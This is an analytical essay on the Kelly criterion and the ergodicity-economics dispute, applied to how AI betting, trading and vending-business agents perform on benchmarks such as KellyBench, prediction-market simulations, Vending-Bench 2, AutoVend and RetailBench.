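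Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that nearly every argument for Kelly either fails or assumes something equivalent to logarithmic utility. The simplest argument for Kelly is that maximising expected value works for one bet but fails over many. Demski answers that if *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the factors by which two independent bets multiply the stock, the expected value of *S*₁*S*₂ is the expected value of *S*₁ times the expected value of *S*₂. An agent that wants the highest average after two bets should therefore seek the highest average on each. Demski argues that anyone who dislikes this result should blame the linear utility function, and shouldn't want to maximise expected money on a single bet either.

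Other defenders say that Kelly gives the best typical result, such as the best median. Demski objects that maximizing the median is a poor rule in general, because someone who cares only about the median is indifferent to a 49% chance of disaster. A rule that looks at a low percentile instead, such as the 2nd, can't choose between plans if a project has an unavoidable 10% chance of total failure, because every plan looks equally bad at that percentile.

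Demski objects that Peters's choice of what to average over time looks arbitrary. Averaging the ratio of one round's wealth to the last, instead of the difference, amounts to taking the logarithm. Peters and Adamou partly answer this by requiring an increasing function and giving conditions under which a suitable one exists. When those conditions hold, the way wealth fluctuates determines the function. But this explains only why someone who wants to maximise growth should use a logarithm, not why anyone should want to maximise growth.

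Demski allows one exception, for competition. SimonM had summarised a theorem by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover as showing that no strategy beats Kelly more than half the time. Taken literally, this is false, because on a single 60/40 bet, a rival who stakes 21% wins slightly more than the Kelly player when both win, and so finishes ahead 60% of the time. Bell and Cover's result concerns a game in which players can first exchange their starting money for a fair random amount, which removes the advantage of such narrow victories.

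By the end, the two writers nearly agreed. SimonM accepted that Kelly maximises logarithmic utility and gave little weight to Peters's argument. Demski still thought Kelly was a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility seems roughly logarithmic in money. That is evidence about people and doesn't carry over to an agent with some other goal.

### The economists' replies

The best-known reply from economists is *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020), by Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang. They deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity, since it compares gambles without using averages over time. They also give an example that is awkward for the growth criterion. One option is certain to shrink $10,000 to half a cent in three rounds. The other gives a 99.9% chance of $10 million and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The criterion ranks the first option higher because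 the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of ending with nothing counts as worse than any finite loss.

Peters could correctly answer that someone who kept taking the second option would eventually lose everything, but that doesn't help a person who will face the choice only once. The example also counts against expected utility theorists who take logarithmic utility literally, since they would have to make the same choice. It shows that no sensible person's preferences follow the logarithm all the way down to zero.

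Matthew Ford and John Kay renewed the criticism in *The limitations of growth-optimal approaches to decisionmaking under uncertainty* (2023). Ford has argued that writers on ergodicity wrongly treat expected utility as a theory of one-off gambles, when any finite run of compounding bets can be rewritten as a single gamble. The ten double-or-nothing bets, for instance, have the same payoffs and probabilities as one ticket with a 0.6% chance of paying 1,024 times its price. Someone who would buy the ticket but refuse the ten bets therefore needs to explain why.

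Oliver Hulme, Peters and nine colleagues replied to Ford and Kay in the same journal that year, arguing that growth maximisation maps onto expected utility. Both sides can claim this as support. Critics take it to mean that ergodicity economics, as Peters and his colleagues call their approach, is a special case of a theory they already had. Supporters see an explanation of where utility functions come from, one that attributes them to circumstances rather than to personality, as economists usually do.

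Toda goes much further and calls the approach pseudoscience, mainly because it yields few testable predictions. Toda also says that Peters and his collaborators overstate their results and publish mostly outside economics. The label is hard to defend because the approach does make testable predictions. One is Toda's own portfolio formula, as Toda concedes, and another is that people's risk-taking should change when returns start to compound.

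Toda's better objection is a practical problem. Suppose someone earns a wage in youth and middle age, spends part of it, invests the rest, and then retires. Given a utility function, expected utility theory has a standard method for working out how much they should invest at each stage. Toda can't find an answer in ergodicity economics, and it is hard to see how maximizing growth alone could provide one, since someone who wanted only growth would never spend anything.

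Lawson is more sympathetic and asks what preferences a growth-maximiser must have. The answer takes the form of five axioms. Four resemble those of expected utility theory:

- The agent can rank all wealth processes consistently.
- No process is so good or so bad that mixing in a tiny amount of it always decides the matter.
- Mixing the same third process into two others doesn't reverse their ranking.
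- More money is better.

The fifth axiom, ergodicity, requires the agent to rank processes by the long-run growth of some function of wealth. Lawson notes that without it, the framework would be almost the same as expected utility theory, and the agent would still have to choose a function.

The axioms don't fit together perfectly. Lawson mixes processes by combining their wealth, as in a portfolio, rather than their probabilities. If three funds grow at 1%, 2% and 3% a year, a portfolio with any money in the 3% fund will eventually grow at 3%. A strict growth-maximiser therefore prefers it to the 2% fund, however small that share is, which contradicts the second axiom. Still, the exercise shows that the wish for long-run growth is a preference like any other and doesn't follow from the mathematics of compounding. Lawson also concedes that the axiom concerns an infinite future, whereas life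 is "pre-asymptotic".

### The Copenhagen experiment

People may in fact respond to compounding, whether or not they should. Meder, Rabe and colleagues tested this in Copenhagen (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2019; final version 2021). Eighteen people made choices in a brain scanner on two separate days, starting each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155).

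Participants first spent about an hour learning how nine abstract images changed their money. On the additive day, each image added or subtracted a fixed amount, up to 428 kroner. On the multiplicative day, each image multiplied the total by a fixed factor, from about 0.45 to about 2.24. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, without seeing the results as they went. Each gamble consisted of two images, with an even chance of getting either. At the end of each day, the researchers picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes to the participant's money.

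In 25 of the 312 choices, an agent with linear utility and one with logarithmic utility would choose differently. Participants took the logarithmic agent's option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% on the additive day. The additive result shows no sign of the linear preference that the theory predicts for that day.

Meder and colleagues also used all 312 choices to estimate each person's relative risk aversion. The theory predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values for the group were 0.15 and 1.15, and the average increase was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17. Every participant was closer to the predicted pair of values than to having the same risk aversion on both days. This is strong evidence that something about the multiplicative day made these 18 people more cautious.

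It is less certain what that something was. Doctor, Wakker and Wang object that the two days also differed in how ambiguous the gambles seemed and how hard the sums were. They add that the researchers should have compared the growth theory with versions of expected utility theory meant for many periods, rather than the single-decision versions they used. According to a later analysis, a multi-period version predicts a similar shift.

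The payment rules raise a further doubt. Only ten outcomes counted each day, too few for growth-maximisers to be almost sure of coming out ahead. The researchers also limited each day's payout to between 0 and 2,000 kroner. The instructions they quote don't mention the upper limit, but a participant who suspected one could have been cautious on the multiplicative day while still maximising expected value, because a few lucky images could take the total far past the limit. Meder and colleagues make no formal claim beyond these participants and this task, and they call for replication at several centres.

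Even a perfect replication would not settle the dispute with Samuelson. If people do become more cautious when returns compound, that might be because they care about growth, or because caution has usually served them well in such settings. Neither explanation shows that an agent with a different goal should also become more cautious.

### When designers choose the goal

A software agent's attitude to risk follows from the goal its designers give it, through training or instructions, rather than from a lifelong preference that an economist could discover. If the designers want long-run growth and returns compound, Peters would have the agent maximise the growth rate and Samuelson would have it maximise expected logarithmic utility. Both rules lead to the same bet sizes, so the designers don't need to decide who is right here.

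If they reward the agent for its expected final balance instead, an agent that pursues this goal perfectly will stake everything on each bet in the ten-bet game and leave them with nothing 99.4% of the time. Peters would say they asked for the wrong quantity, while Samuelson would say that if the result dismays them, their preferences were never linear. Either way, the remedy is to change the goal. An agent that switched to Kelly stakes without telling them, because the game is non-ergodic, would be overriding its instructions.

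Designers who don't know what they want can look at the possible results for the number of rounds the agent will play. In the ten-bet game, they could ask whether they would swap the 0.6% chance of $102,400 for a certain $200. A designer with linear preferences would refuse, since the chance is worth $619 on average. One who accepts has a reason to make the agent more cautious than an expected-value maximiser, though not necessarily as cautious as a Kelly bettor. For example, a designer with square-root utility would accept the $200 but want stakes of 38%, nearly twice the Kelly fraction.

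## Do trading and betting agents meet the conditions?

An agent that bets from a single bankroll and reinvests its winnings is the closest real counterpart to the compounding coin game. Each result changes the amount available for the next bet, payouts are proportional to the stake, and the agent doesn't get losing stakes back. All six conditions can hold at once, at least while the bankroll is small. But the Kelly criterion helps only an agent that has an edge and can estimate it, and many of the agents tested so far had no edge.

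### A football season on one bankroll

*KellyBench*, which the company General Reasoning released in April 2026, directly tests such an agent. The agent starts with £220 and bets through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which takes about 120 matchdays. For each match it sees real bookmakers' odds and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 total goals. It can stake up to its whole bankroll at the quoted odds. After each matchday it receives the results and player statistics, and it can write and run its own forecasting software throughout.

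The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, and nobody withdraws profits, tops up losses or caps the payoff. Because returns compound and the designers have chosen logarithmic utility, the dispute between Peters and Samuelson doesn't matter here. A season is long enough to expose ruinous stakes, but too short to distinguish the Kelly stake from, say, half of it.

The developers ran five language models through the season five times each.

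| Model | Mean return | Worst and best run | Runs that lost everything | Forecast error minus the market's | How the runs sized their bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | −32.9%, +34.1% | 0 | 0.016 | Mostly 4–8% of the bankroll |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −44.7%, +21.5% | 0 | 0.016 | 15–25% of the Kelly stake, but often a £2–5 minimum |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100%, −14.3% | 1 | 0.054 | 5% of the bankroll, quarter Kelly or full Kelly |
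| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100%, +33.7% | 3 | 0.068 | Fixed amounts or 5–10% of the Kelly stake |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100%, −77.7% | 2 | 0.080 | Mostly improvised fixed amounts |

These scores date from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Only three of the 25 runs made money, and luck played a large part. The best GPT-5.4 run finished about £75 up, but it made £78 from a single £8.64 bet at odds of 10 on Arsenal v Aston Villa.

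The models' training data extends past the end of the season, so it may include some of the results. The developers told the agents to follow fixed rules instead of relying on memory, and saw no sign of cheating. Any leaked results should have raised the returns.

As the last column of the table shows, an agent may not compound its returns even when the task allows it. One Gemini run calculated every stake as a share of a fixed £200 instead of its actual bankroll, so its stakes never grew with its winnings. It still returned 33.7%, the second-best result of all 25. Another Gemini run bet a flat £10 each time, so its stakes didn't compound either, but it had only £220 to lose and went bankrupt.

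### How much of the loss came from bad forecasts?

An agent can lose money by staking too much even if it forecasts well, but if it forecasts poorly it loses money at any stake. The table helps to separate these two causes by reporting forecast error as *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. On the bets they placed, all five models had a higher log loss than the bookmakers' odds.

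When an agent bets the full Kelly stake, its average logarithmic growth per bet equals the market's log loss minus its own. If the agent gives a bet a probability *p* of winning and the odds imply a probability *q*, the full Kelly stake is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of the bankroll. A win then multiplies the bankroll by *p*/*q*, and a loss multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). With the 60/40 coin at even money, for example, the stake is 20%, a win multiplies the bankroll by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

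Full Kelly stakes would have shrunk the bankroll by about 1.6% per bet for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and by nearly 8% for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets in an average run. At full Kelly, it would have lost about 84% of its bankroll if each bet had settled before the next. It actually lost 7.9%, because it staked much less than full Kelly based on its own forecasts.

The bookmakers also built in a margin. The implied probabilities of a match's outcomes added up to about 105.3%, so a bettor with no information beyond the odds can expect to lose about 5p for every pound staked. The correct Kelly stake for such a bettor is zero. The rules require at least one bet per matchday but allow penny bets, and 120 of those can lose no more than £1.20. An agent that recognised it had no edge could therefore have finished less than 1% down, ahead of the average for every model. One GPT-5.4 run came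 close to this policy. It found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the closing odds and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

Bad sizing then turned moderate losses into severe ones. In nine of the 25 runs, the agent had no systematic way of choosing stakes. In seven runs, possibly including some of those nine, the agent wrote code for the Kelly criterion but never used it when placing bets. In one of those seven, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but repeatedly misformatted its commands, and a malformed command put 98% of its remaining bankroll on Burnley against Luton. On the second matchday of another run, Gemini placed thirteen bets totalling 38% of its bankroll, and it never recovered.

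Running the unused Kelly code would have prevented some of these accidents, but it couldn't have made losing forecasts profitable, because the function takes the agent's probability as an input and cannot check it.

The developers also tested whether people could beat these odds. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, given a week to build a system, made 5.1% from 39 bets. The system's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over the season. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. One season is too short to judge any of these strategies, but the 39 bets suggest that profitable opportunities were rare and that an agent betting several times a weekend was mostly paying the bookmaker's margin.

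### The same forecasts with and without compounding

A larger comparison comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) collected 94,453 forecasts by 18 versions of AI models, along with the market prices at the time. They simulated several ways of betting on the same forecasts, assuming that orders never moved the price.

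Most of the methods divide a fixed budget among all the markets, so a win in one market doesn't increase the stake in another. The method that Gu and colleagues recommend buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. It returned between −6.8% and +38.9% of the money spent, and ten of the 18 versions made a profit. Under the Kelly method, the agent bets on one market after another from a running bankroll. Subtracting their reported differences from the fixed-budget returns gives −100% for 17 of the 18 versions. The exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, gained about 1,250%, but that estimate is close to meaningless. When they resampled the events, the 95% interval for its advantage over the fixed budget ran from a near-total loss to more than 200 million percentage points.

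A return on money spent isn't directly comparable with the growth of a bankroll over a long sequence of bets. One of the other methods is a fairer comparison, because it divides a fixed budget using the same ratio of edge to odds as the Kelly method. Its returns range from about −3% to +18%. The forecasts and the relative sizes of the bets were similar, so the collapse must come from the absolute size of the stakes and from carrying the results forward.

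Gu and colleagues explain that the Kelly method sizes bets as if every disagreement with the market were a real edge. When the forecast is badly wrong, the stake is far too large, and a single loss can use up the bankroll, leaving nothing to bet on later forecasts. With a fixed budget, the same mistake loses only the share set aside for that market.

Part of the collapse probably comes from the printed stake formula, |*p* − *q*|/(1 − *q*), which is correct only for a bet that the event will happen. For a bet that it won't, the correct stake is (*q* − *p*)/*q*. If the market price *q* implies 90% and the model's forecast *p* is 80%, the correct stake against the event is 11% of the bankroll. The printed formula gives 100%, on a bet that has only a 20% chance of winning by the model's own forecast. If the forecast is 70%, the printed formula gives a stake of twice the bankroll, and the simulation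 allowed borrowing for such cases.

The results fit this explanation. Five of the 18 versions had better log scores than the market, and correct Kelly stakes should have made money for all five, but four of them ended at −100%. The other 13 would have lost money even with correct stakes, though probably less abruptly. The study is therefore good evidence that compounding magnifies errors in both forecasts and formulas, but poor evidence about how Kelly betting performs when an agent calculates the stakes correctly.

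A forecaster can be more accurate than the market by some measures and still lose money with Kelly stakes. In an example from Gu and colleagues, an event has three possible outcomes with true probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. The market puts them at 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster at 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster is closer to the truth by squared error, yet Kelly stakes lose 28% on average. Kelly growth depends on the log score, which heavily penalizes the forecaster for giving only 4% to the most likely outcome.

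Some newer models seem to have an edge. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were more accurate than the market in this dataset, though GPT-5.4, the best performer in the football test, was again less accurate. If a model does have an edge, how much it stakes matters.

### Why full Kelly is reckless when the edge is uncertain

As in the coin game, staking double the Kelly fraction reduces growth far more than staking half of it. An agent that is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its edge should therefore stake less than its best estimate implies.

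Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, simulate an investor who divides money between a bond that pays 5% a round and a stock that is equally likely to rise by half or fall by a third. The correct Kelly stake in the stock is 20% of the bankroll. An investor who wrongly expects the stock to triple or fall by two thirds stakes 46%. By their formula, this investor's bankroll grows by about 4.8% a round in the long run, which is less than both the 5.3% at the correct stake and the 5% from holding only the bond.

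Errors in practice lean towards overestimation, because an agent bets only when it thinks an outcome is more likely than the odds imply. A forecast that is too high is therefore more likely to trigger a bet than one that is too low. On the opening day of *KellyBench*, for instance, newly promoted Burnley lost to the champions, Manchester City. One Claude Opus 4.6 run had given Burnley a 40% chance of winning, while the odds implied 12.5%. That made the apparent edge 220%, and even a quarter of the Kelly stake came to £17.

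The usual remedy is *fractional Kelly*, which means staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, such as a half or a quarter. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives the right fraction by treating it as a correction to the estimate, and notes that the result isn't new.

Let μ be the true edge and *s* the standard deviation of profit per unit staked, as before. Suppose that true edges vary from bet to bet around an average of zero, with variance *A*. The agent doesn't know μ, only an estimate *m*, whose errors are independent of μ and have an average of zero and variance *B*. It stakes a fraction *k* of the Kelly stake that its estimate implies, so *f* = *km*/*s*², and it takes the other side of the bet if *m* is negative. Substituting this into the approximate growth rate, *f*μ − *f*²*s*²/2, gives

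(*km*μ − *k*²*m*²/2)/*s*².

Over many bets, *m*μ averages *A* and *m*² averages *A* + *B*, so the average growth rate is

[*kA* − *k*²(*A* + *B*)/2]/*s*².

This is largest at

*k* = *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If true edges and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true edge is *m* multiplied by the same fraction. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards the average. So fractional Kelly on the raw estimate is the same as full Kelly on the shrunk one, and an agent that has already shrunk its estimate shouldn't cut its stake again for the same reason.

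For example, suppose *s* is 0.45, as in the coin game, and the standard deviation is three percentage points for true edges and four for the errors. The right fraction is 9/(9 + 16) = 36%. When the agent estimates an edge of 5%, its best guess at the true edge is 1.8%, and it should stake about 9% of the bankroll instead of 25%. If it always bets full Kelly on its raw estimates, its bankroll shrinks by about 0.17% per bet, and $100 typically becomes about $18 after 1,000 bets. At 36% of those stakes, the bankroll grows by about 0.08% per bet, and $100 typically becomes about $220. Full Kelly loses money whenever the errors vary more than the true edges, even though the estimates contain real information.

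Betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake isn't enough in a market with a margin. The average bet in *KellyBench* has an edge of about −5%, so the agent should shrink its estimates towards −5% rather than zero. With the same variances, an estimated edge of 5% becomes −5% + 0.36 × 10% = −1.4%, and the agent shouldn't bet. It should bet only if its estimate is above about 9%, whereas quarter Kelly would bet on every positive estimate.

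A bettor can get the same effect by combining its own probabilities with those implied by the odds. Bill Benter, who ran a computerised betting system on Hong Kong horse races, did this and also used fractional Kelly. After its early losses, the Opus run that backed Burnley also rebuilt its model to pull forecasts towards the bookmakers' odds. Its bankroll then recovered from £135 to £219, almost exactly what it had started with.

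### When the stake can't grow with the bankroll

Even an agent with a reliable edge can run into a capacity limit. In real markets, this limit often comes from *market impact*, because a large order uses up the best offers and the rest is filled at progressively worse prices.

Suppose a prediction-market contract costs 50 cents, the agent correctly values it at 60 cents, and every 1,000 contracts it buys push the price up by one cent. Under the Kelly criterion, an agent with $1,000 would stake about $200. That buys roughly 400 contracts and barely moves the price, so the expected profit is about $39. For an agent with $100,000, a 20% stake would be $20,000, which would push the price far above 60 cents, so the agent would pay more for the last contracts than they are worth. The price reaches 60 cents after 10,000 contracts, so the agent should never buy more than that. Those contracts cost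 $5,500 and have an expected profit of $500, which is the most that even an agent with $100 million can expect. For very large bankrolls, the Kelly stake and the stake that maximises expected value are nearly the same, because losing $5,500 would hardly affect the agent's future bets.

Tests on historical data often miss this limit. *KellyBench* accepts every bet at the quoted odds, whatever its size, and the simulations by Gu and colleagues also leave out market impact. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of trading agents published up to the end of September 2026. Researchers gave an explicit account of transaction costs for only 47 of the 80 systems they had tested in real, historical or simulated markets. A test that leaves out costs and market impact lets returns compound at any size, so its final balance may be impossible to reach in practice.

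A firm's own rules can have the same effect. Suppose an agent plays one round of the original coin game a day, and its firm lets it lose no more than $1,000 a day. A losing toss costs 40% of the stake, so the agent can stake at most $2,500, which is the Kelly stake for a bankroll of $10,000. The agent's returns compound while its account is below $10,000, but above that it earns an average of $125 a day however large the account becomes. If the firm instead set the limit at 10% of the account, the agent could stake a quarter of its bankroll at any size, and its returns would keep compounding.

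Withdrawals and top-ups can also limit compounding to part of the time. If a trading desk gives an agent $1 million every January, collects the profits in December and makes up any losses, results compound within the year but not from one year to the next. (If the money belongs to clients, their deposits and withdrawals also affect what carries over.)

### A live trial on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues also tested their method with real money. In April and May 2026, an agent running Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi, a US prediction market, for 26 days. Every two hours, it updated its forecasts and moved its holdings towards new targets. It began with $200 and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80%.

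Even with an account this small, the agent faced some obstacles that simulations leave out. Only 236 of its 396 orders went through, and fees came to $26.31, or 13% of the starting money. The profit depended heavily on a few trades. Two of the 129 markets, one on the US petroleum reserve and one on presidential executive orders, brought in about $65 of the $161 gain. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

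The stakes probably didn't compound. Gu and colleagues don't say whether the agent adjusted them to its balance, but the method they recommend bases the number of contracts on the gap between forecast and price. In the market on executive orders, the gap was 35 cents and the agent bought 35 contracts at 37 cents each, for about $13. The model estimated a 69% chance of winning that bet, so full Kelly would have staked about half of the account, or roughly $100 if the balance was still near $200. If the agent always bought one contract per cent of gap, it would have made the same $13 bet with $2,000 in the account. Its returns would then have been additive, and the 80% gain would be weak evidence of what it could earn by reinvesting.

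## Do agents that run a business meet the conditions?

A business can run for a very long time without compounding. An agent that runs a shop may reinvest its takings in goods for months, much as a bettor stakes one bankroll repeatedly, but it usually doesn't meet the second of the six conditions, that a larger stake earns the same rate of return. A bettor with twice the bankroll can often bet twice as much, but doubling a shop's cash doesn't bring in more customers.

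### One vending machine for a year

The best-known test of such agents is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a language model manages one vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders goods by email, moves deliveries into the machine and sets prices. The run ends early if the agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

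Five of the six conditions hold. The money carries over from day to day, the agent keeps its profits, nobody covers its losses, a year contains hundreds of decisions, and the score is the final bank balance, with no upper limit.

Whether the remaining condition holds depends on how the simulator calculates sales. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the method for the original version of the test. The simulator multiplies each product's base daily sales by factors for price, day of the week, month, weather and product variety, then adds random noise and caps sales at the number of units in the machine. The agent's bank balance is not part of the calculation. The machine has twelve slots, so extra money raises sales only until the agent has filled them with the right products.

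Stocking the vending machine costs little. In the most profitable run of the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 60 cans of Red Bull, its bestseller, for $117. It was selling six or seven cans a day, so the order covered about nine days.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting balance, using a weak model, GPT-4o mini. If returns were proportional to the stock, an agent that started with $2,500 should have sold about five times as much as one that started with $500. It sold only slightly more, and the five runs varied too much to be sure of even that difference. An agent that started with $100 sold much less, because the daily fee left it little time to place a first order. A stronger model might have used the extra money better, but the pattern fits the rules, under which extra cash is of little use once an agent has enough to operate.

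Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn $206 a day for 302 days of the year, after 63 days to get the business going. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the total at roughly $63,000 a year. Under this estimate, the agent earns the same $206 a day whether it has $5,000 or $50,000 in the bank, so its returns are additive for most of the year.

### About six weeks of compounding

In the early weeks, though, an agent with $500 may be unable to buy everything the machine could sell. Suppose its capital earns 40% a week until profit reaches $1,442 a week, which is seven times $206. (The 40% is illustrative and does not come from the test.) The agent needs $1,442/0.4 = $3,605 of working capital to reach this limit. Its capital grows from $500 to $700, $980, $1,372, $1,921, $2,689 and $3,765, so it passes the limit after about six weeks. It then adds $1,442 in each of the remaining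 46 weeks and ends the year with about $70,100. Without the limit, it would end with about $20 billion.

The compounding phase would last about 15 weeks at an assumed rate of 20% a week, and less than two weeks at 100%.

A loss costs far more in the first phase than in the second, because it also delays everything that follows.

| Week | Stock | How much losing $250 lowers the final balance |
|---|---|---|
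| 0 | $500 | $2,960 |
| 3 | $1,372 | $900 |
| 6 | $3,765 | $290 |
| 24 | $29,700 | $250 |

The first row follows from the time it takes to double the stock. At 40% a week, doubling takes about two weeks, so an agent that loses half its stock reaches the limit two weeks late and misses two weeks of full income. More generally, an agent with a stock of *K* below the limit needs ln(3,605/*K*)/ln 1.4 weeks to reach it. With *T* weeks left, its final balance is approximately

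3,605 + 1,442 × [*T* − ln(3,605/*K*)/ln 1.4].

This rises with the logarithm of *K*. An agent maximizing its expected final balance should therefore treat its early stock almost exactly as a Kelly bettor would, even though its goal is linear. Once the stock is above the limit, the final balance is *K* + 1,442*T*, so each extra dollar of stock adds one dollar to the final balance. The approximation fails when the stock is close to zero, because the agent could not then reach the limit within the year.

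Suppliers in *Vending-Bench 2* may try to cheat the agent, so its first order is a gamble. Suppose the first supplier has a 10% chance of taking the money and delivering nothing, and all later orders are safe. If the agent spends the whole $500, it will have either $700 or nothing after a week. Its expected stock is $630, more than any smaller order would give. But an agent with nothing left can't restart, so its expected final balance is 90% of $70,100, or about $63,100.

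The Kelly formula gives a stake of 0.9 − 0.1/0.4 = 65%, or $325. After a week, the agent has either $630 or $175, and falling to $175 delays reaching the limit by only about four weeks. Its expected final balance is about $69,100. Ordering less lowers next week's expected stock by $45 but raises the expected final balance by $6,000. Most of that gain comes from avoiding a permanent loss, and the rest from avoiding delay.

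By week 24 the same risk hardly matters. Filling the machine costs about $3,600, which is 12% of the agent's capital, while the Kelly stake would be about $19,300. The full order is therefore better for both growth and expected value, and a smaller one would only leave slots empty.

Near the end of the year, the agent has a different reason to order less. Only money in the bank counts towards the score, so the agent should stop buying goods that it can't sell before the deadline, even if it has plenty of money.

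### What limits the agents in practice

GPT-6 Astra leads the published results with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The highest of these averages is only about a quarter of the estimate for good play.

Lack of capital can't explain the gap. Astra earned about $288 a week on average, and a 40% weekly return would produce that from only about $720 of working capital. Most of the money it accumulated must have had no use in the business. Andon Labs finds that the most successful models work steadily through the year and buy at good prices, either by haggling or by finding better suppliers. An agent's ability to do these things doesn't depend much on how much money it has.

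The leaderboard also lets readers average the runs by geometric mean instead of arithmetic mean. The geometric mean ranks models by their average log balance, as Kelly's rule would, and so favours consistent results over a few very high ones. This is a choice about how to score the runs and doesn't show that returns compound, since the same average can be calculated for balances that grew linearly.

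The clearest evidence on the shape of growth comes from a larger test of the same kind. In October 2026, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents run 20 vending machines for 180 days from a starting balance of 40,000 yuan. The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, finished with an average of 309,350 yuan in cash and unsold goods. Reaching that total through steady exponential growth would have required about 1.1% a day, with daily gains around day 150 about four times as large as those around day 30. Instead, average daily gains fell between those two periods for all five models, and daily gains fell in 13 of the 15 runs. Some of the fall may reflect the season or rising costs, but it is still hard to reconcile with a business that compounds.

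### When profits can buy growth

A business can grow beyond the limits of one site by using its profits to open another. Suppose each shop costs $100,000 to open and earns $25,000 a year. The first shop pays for a second after four years, the two together pay for a third after two more, and the chain reaches eight shops after a little over ten years. Reinvesting this way compounds over decades, but an agent that runs one shop for a few months won't earn enough to open a second.

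Test environments usually rule out this kind of expansion. Four of the six business simulations that Shi and colleagues compare give the agent a single site. For four of the tests, the table shows what the agent carries forward, what it can buy with its profits, and what stops it from growing.

| Test | Carried forward | What profits can buy | What caps growth | What ends a run early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
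| Vending-Bench 2 | Cash and goods | More or better goods | Demand at one machine | More than ten days of unpaid fees |
| AutoVend | Cash and goods | Goods for 20 machines | 200 units per machine, and demand | Nothing |
| RetailBench | Cash and goods | Goods for one supermarket | 40 products on the shelves, 15,000 units in all | Failure to keep the store running |
| E-Commerce Bench | Cash and goods | Goods for online stores | At most four stores | Ten days in a row with a negative bank balance |

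*AutoVend* has 20 sites, but returns don't compound, even at the start. An agent's cash can go negative without limit, and the debt neither accrues interest nor ends the run. An agent with an empty account can therefore fill every machine on credit, so profits don't let it buy anything it couldn't buy already. The agent's final score is 40,000 yuan plus the sum of its daily profits and losses.

Demand in *AutoVend* also levels off by design. If *W* is the total appeal of the goods in a machine and *U* represents the appeal of buying nothing, the average number of customers who try to buy something each day is

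*UW*/(*U* + *W*).

Doubling *W* when it is small nearly doubles sales, but sales cannot exceed *U*. By the simulator's estimate, a fully stocked machine sells about 1.42 times as much as a typical real one.

An agent in *AutoVend* that wants the highest expected score should maximise its expected profit. It still has ordinary reasons for caution, such as the 35 yuan it pays for each visit to a machine and the 1,000 yuan fine for every expired item it sells. But it should count these as costs when it estimates profit, rather than bet less because they might compound.

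Agents in *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) can fail, and many do. Each runs a supermarket with a budget of 30,000 and pays rent of 600 a day, so the money would last 50 days if the agent did nothing. In their best runs, two of the seven models lasted the full 180 days and one lasted 130. The other four lasted 58 to 73 days, which is 8 to 23 days longer than if they had done nothing.

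No model made a profit. GPT-5.5 came closest, finishing with a net worth of 24,351, below the starting budget. A hand-written policy with access to hidden information finished with 131,510, so the store could be profitable. An agent running the store has good reason to protect its cash because rent can force it out of business, which is a risk of ruin rather than an effect of compounding.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) reports its scores as multiples, but this doesn't show that a business compounds. Its agents start with 100,000 yuan and trade for a year, and their score is their final assets divided by that sum. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which strategy is best, so an agent that maximises its average multiple also maximises its expected final assets, and may gamble to do so. To reward growth in Kelly's sense, the designers would have to average the logarithm of the multiple. They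 would also have to decide how to treat bankrupt runs, which currently count towards the average like any others but could outweigh all the rest in an average of logarithms.

The word "compounding" can mislead too. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated startup in which a growing payroll and hostile clients give bad decisions compounding consequences. Here the word means that one mistake makes later ones more damaging, as when an agent accepts a bad contract and then struggles to pay its staff. This is a reason for care, but it doesn't make gains and losses proportional to the stock.

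The final balances don't show whether the agents' returns compounded. The best model in that test, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million in a year. It could have done so by earning a constant $2,900 a day or by growing at 0.5% a day. Only the daily balances could show which happened, and even they might be misleading if the agent had better clients by the time it was richer.

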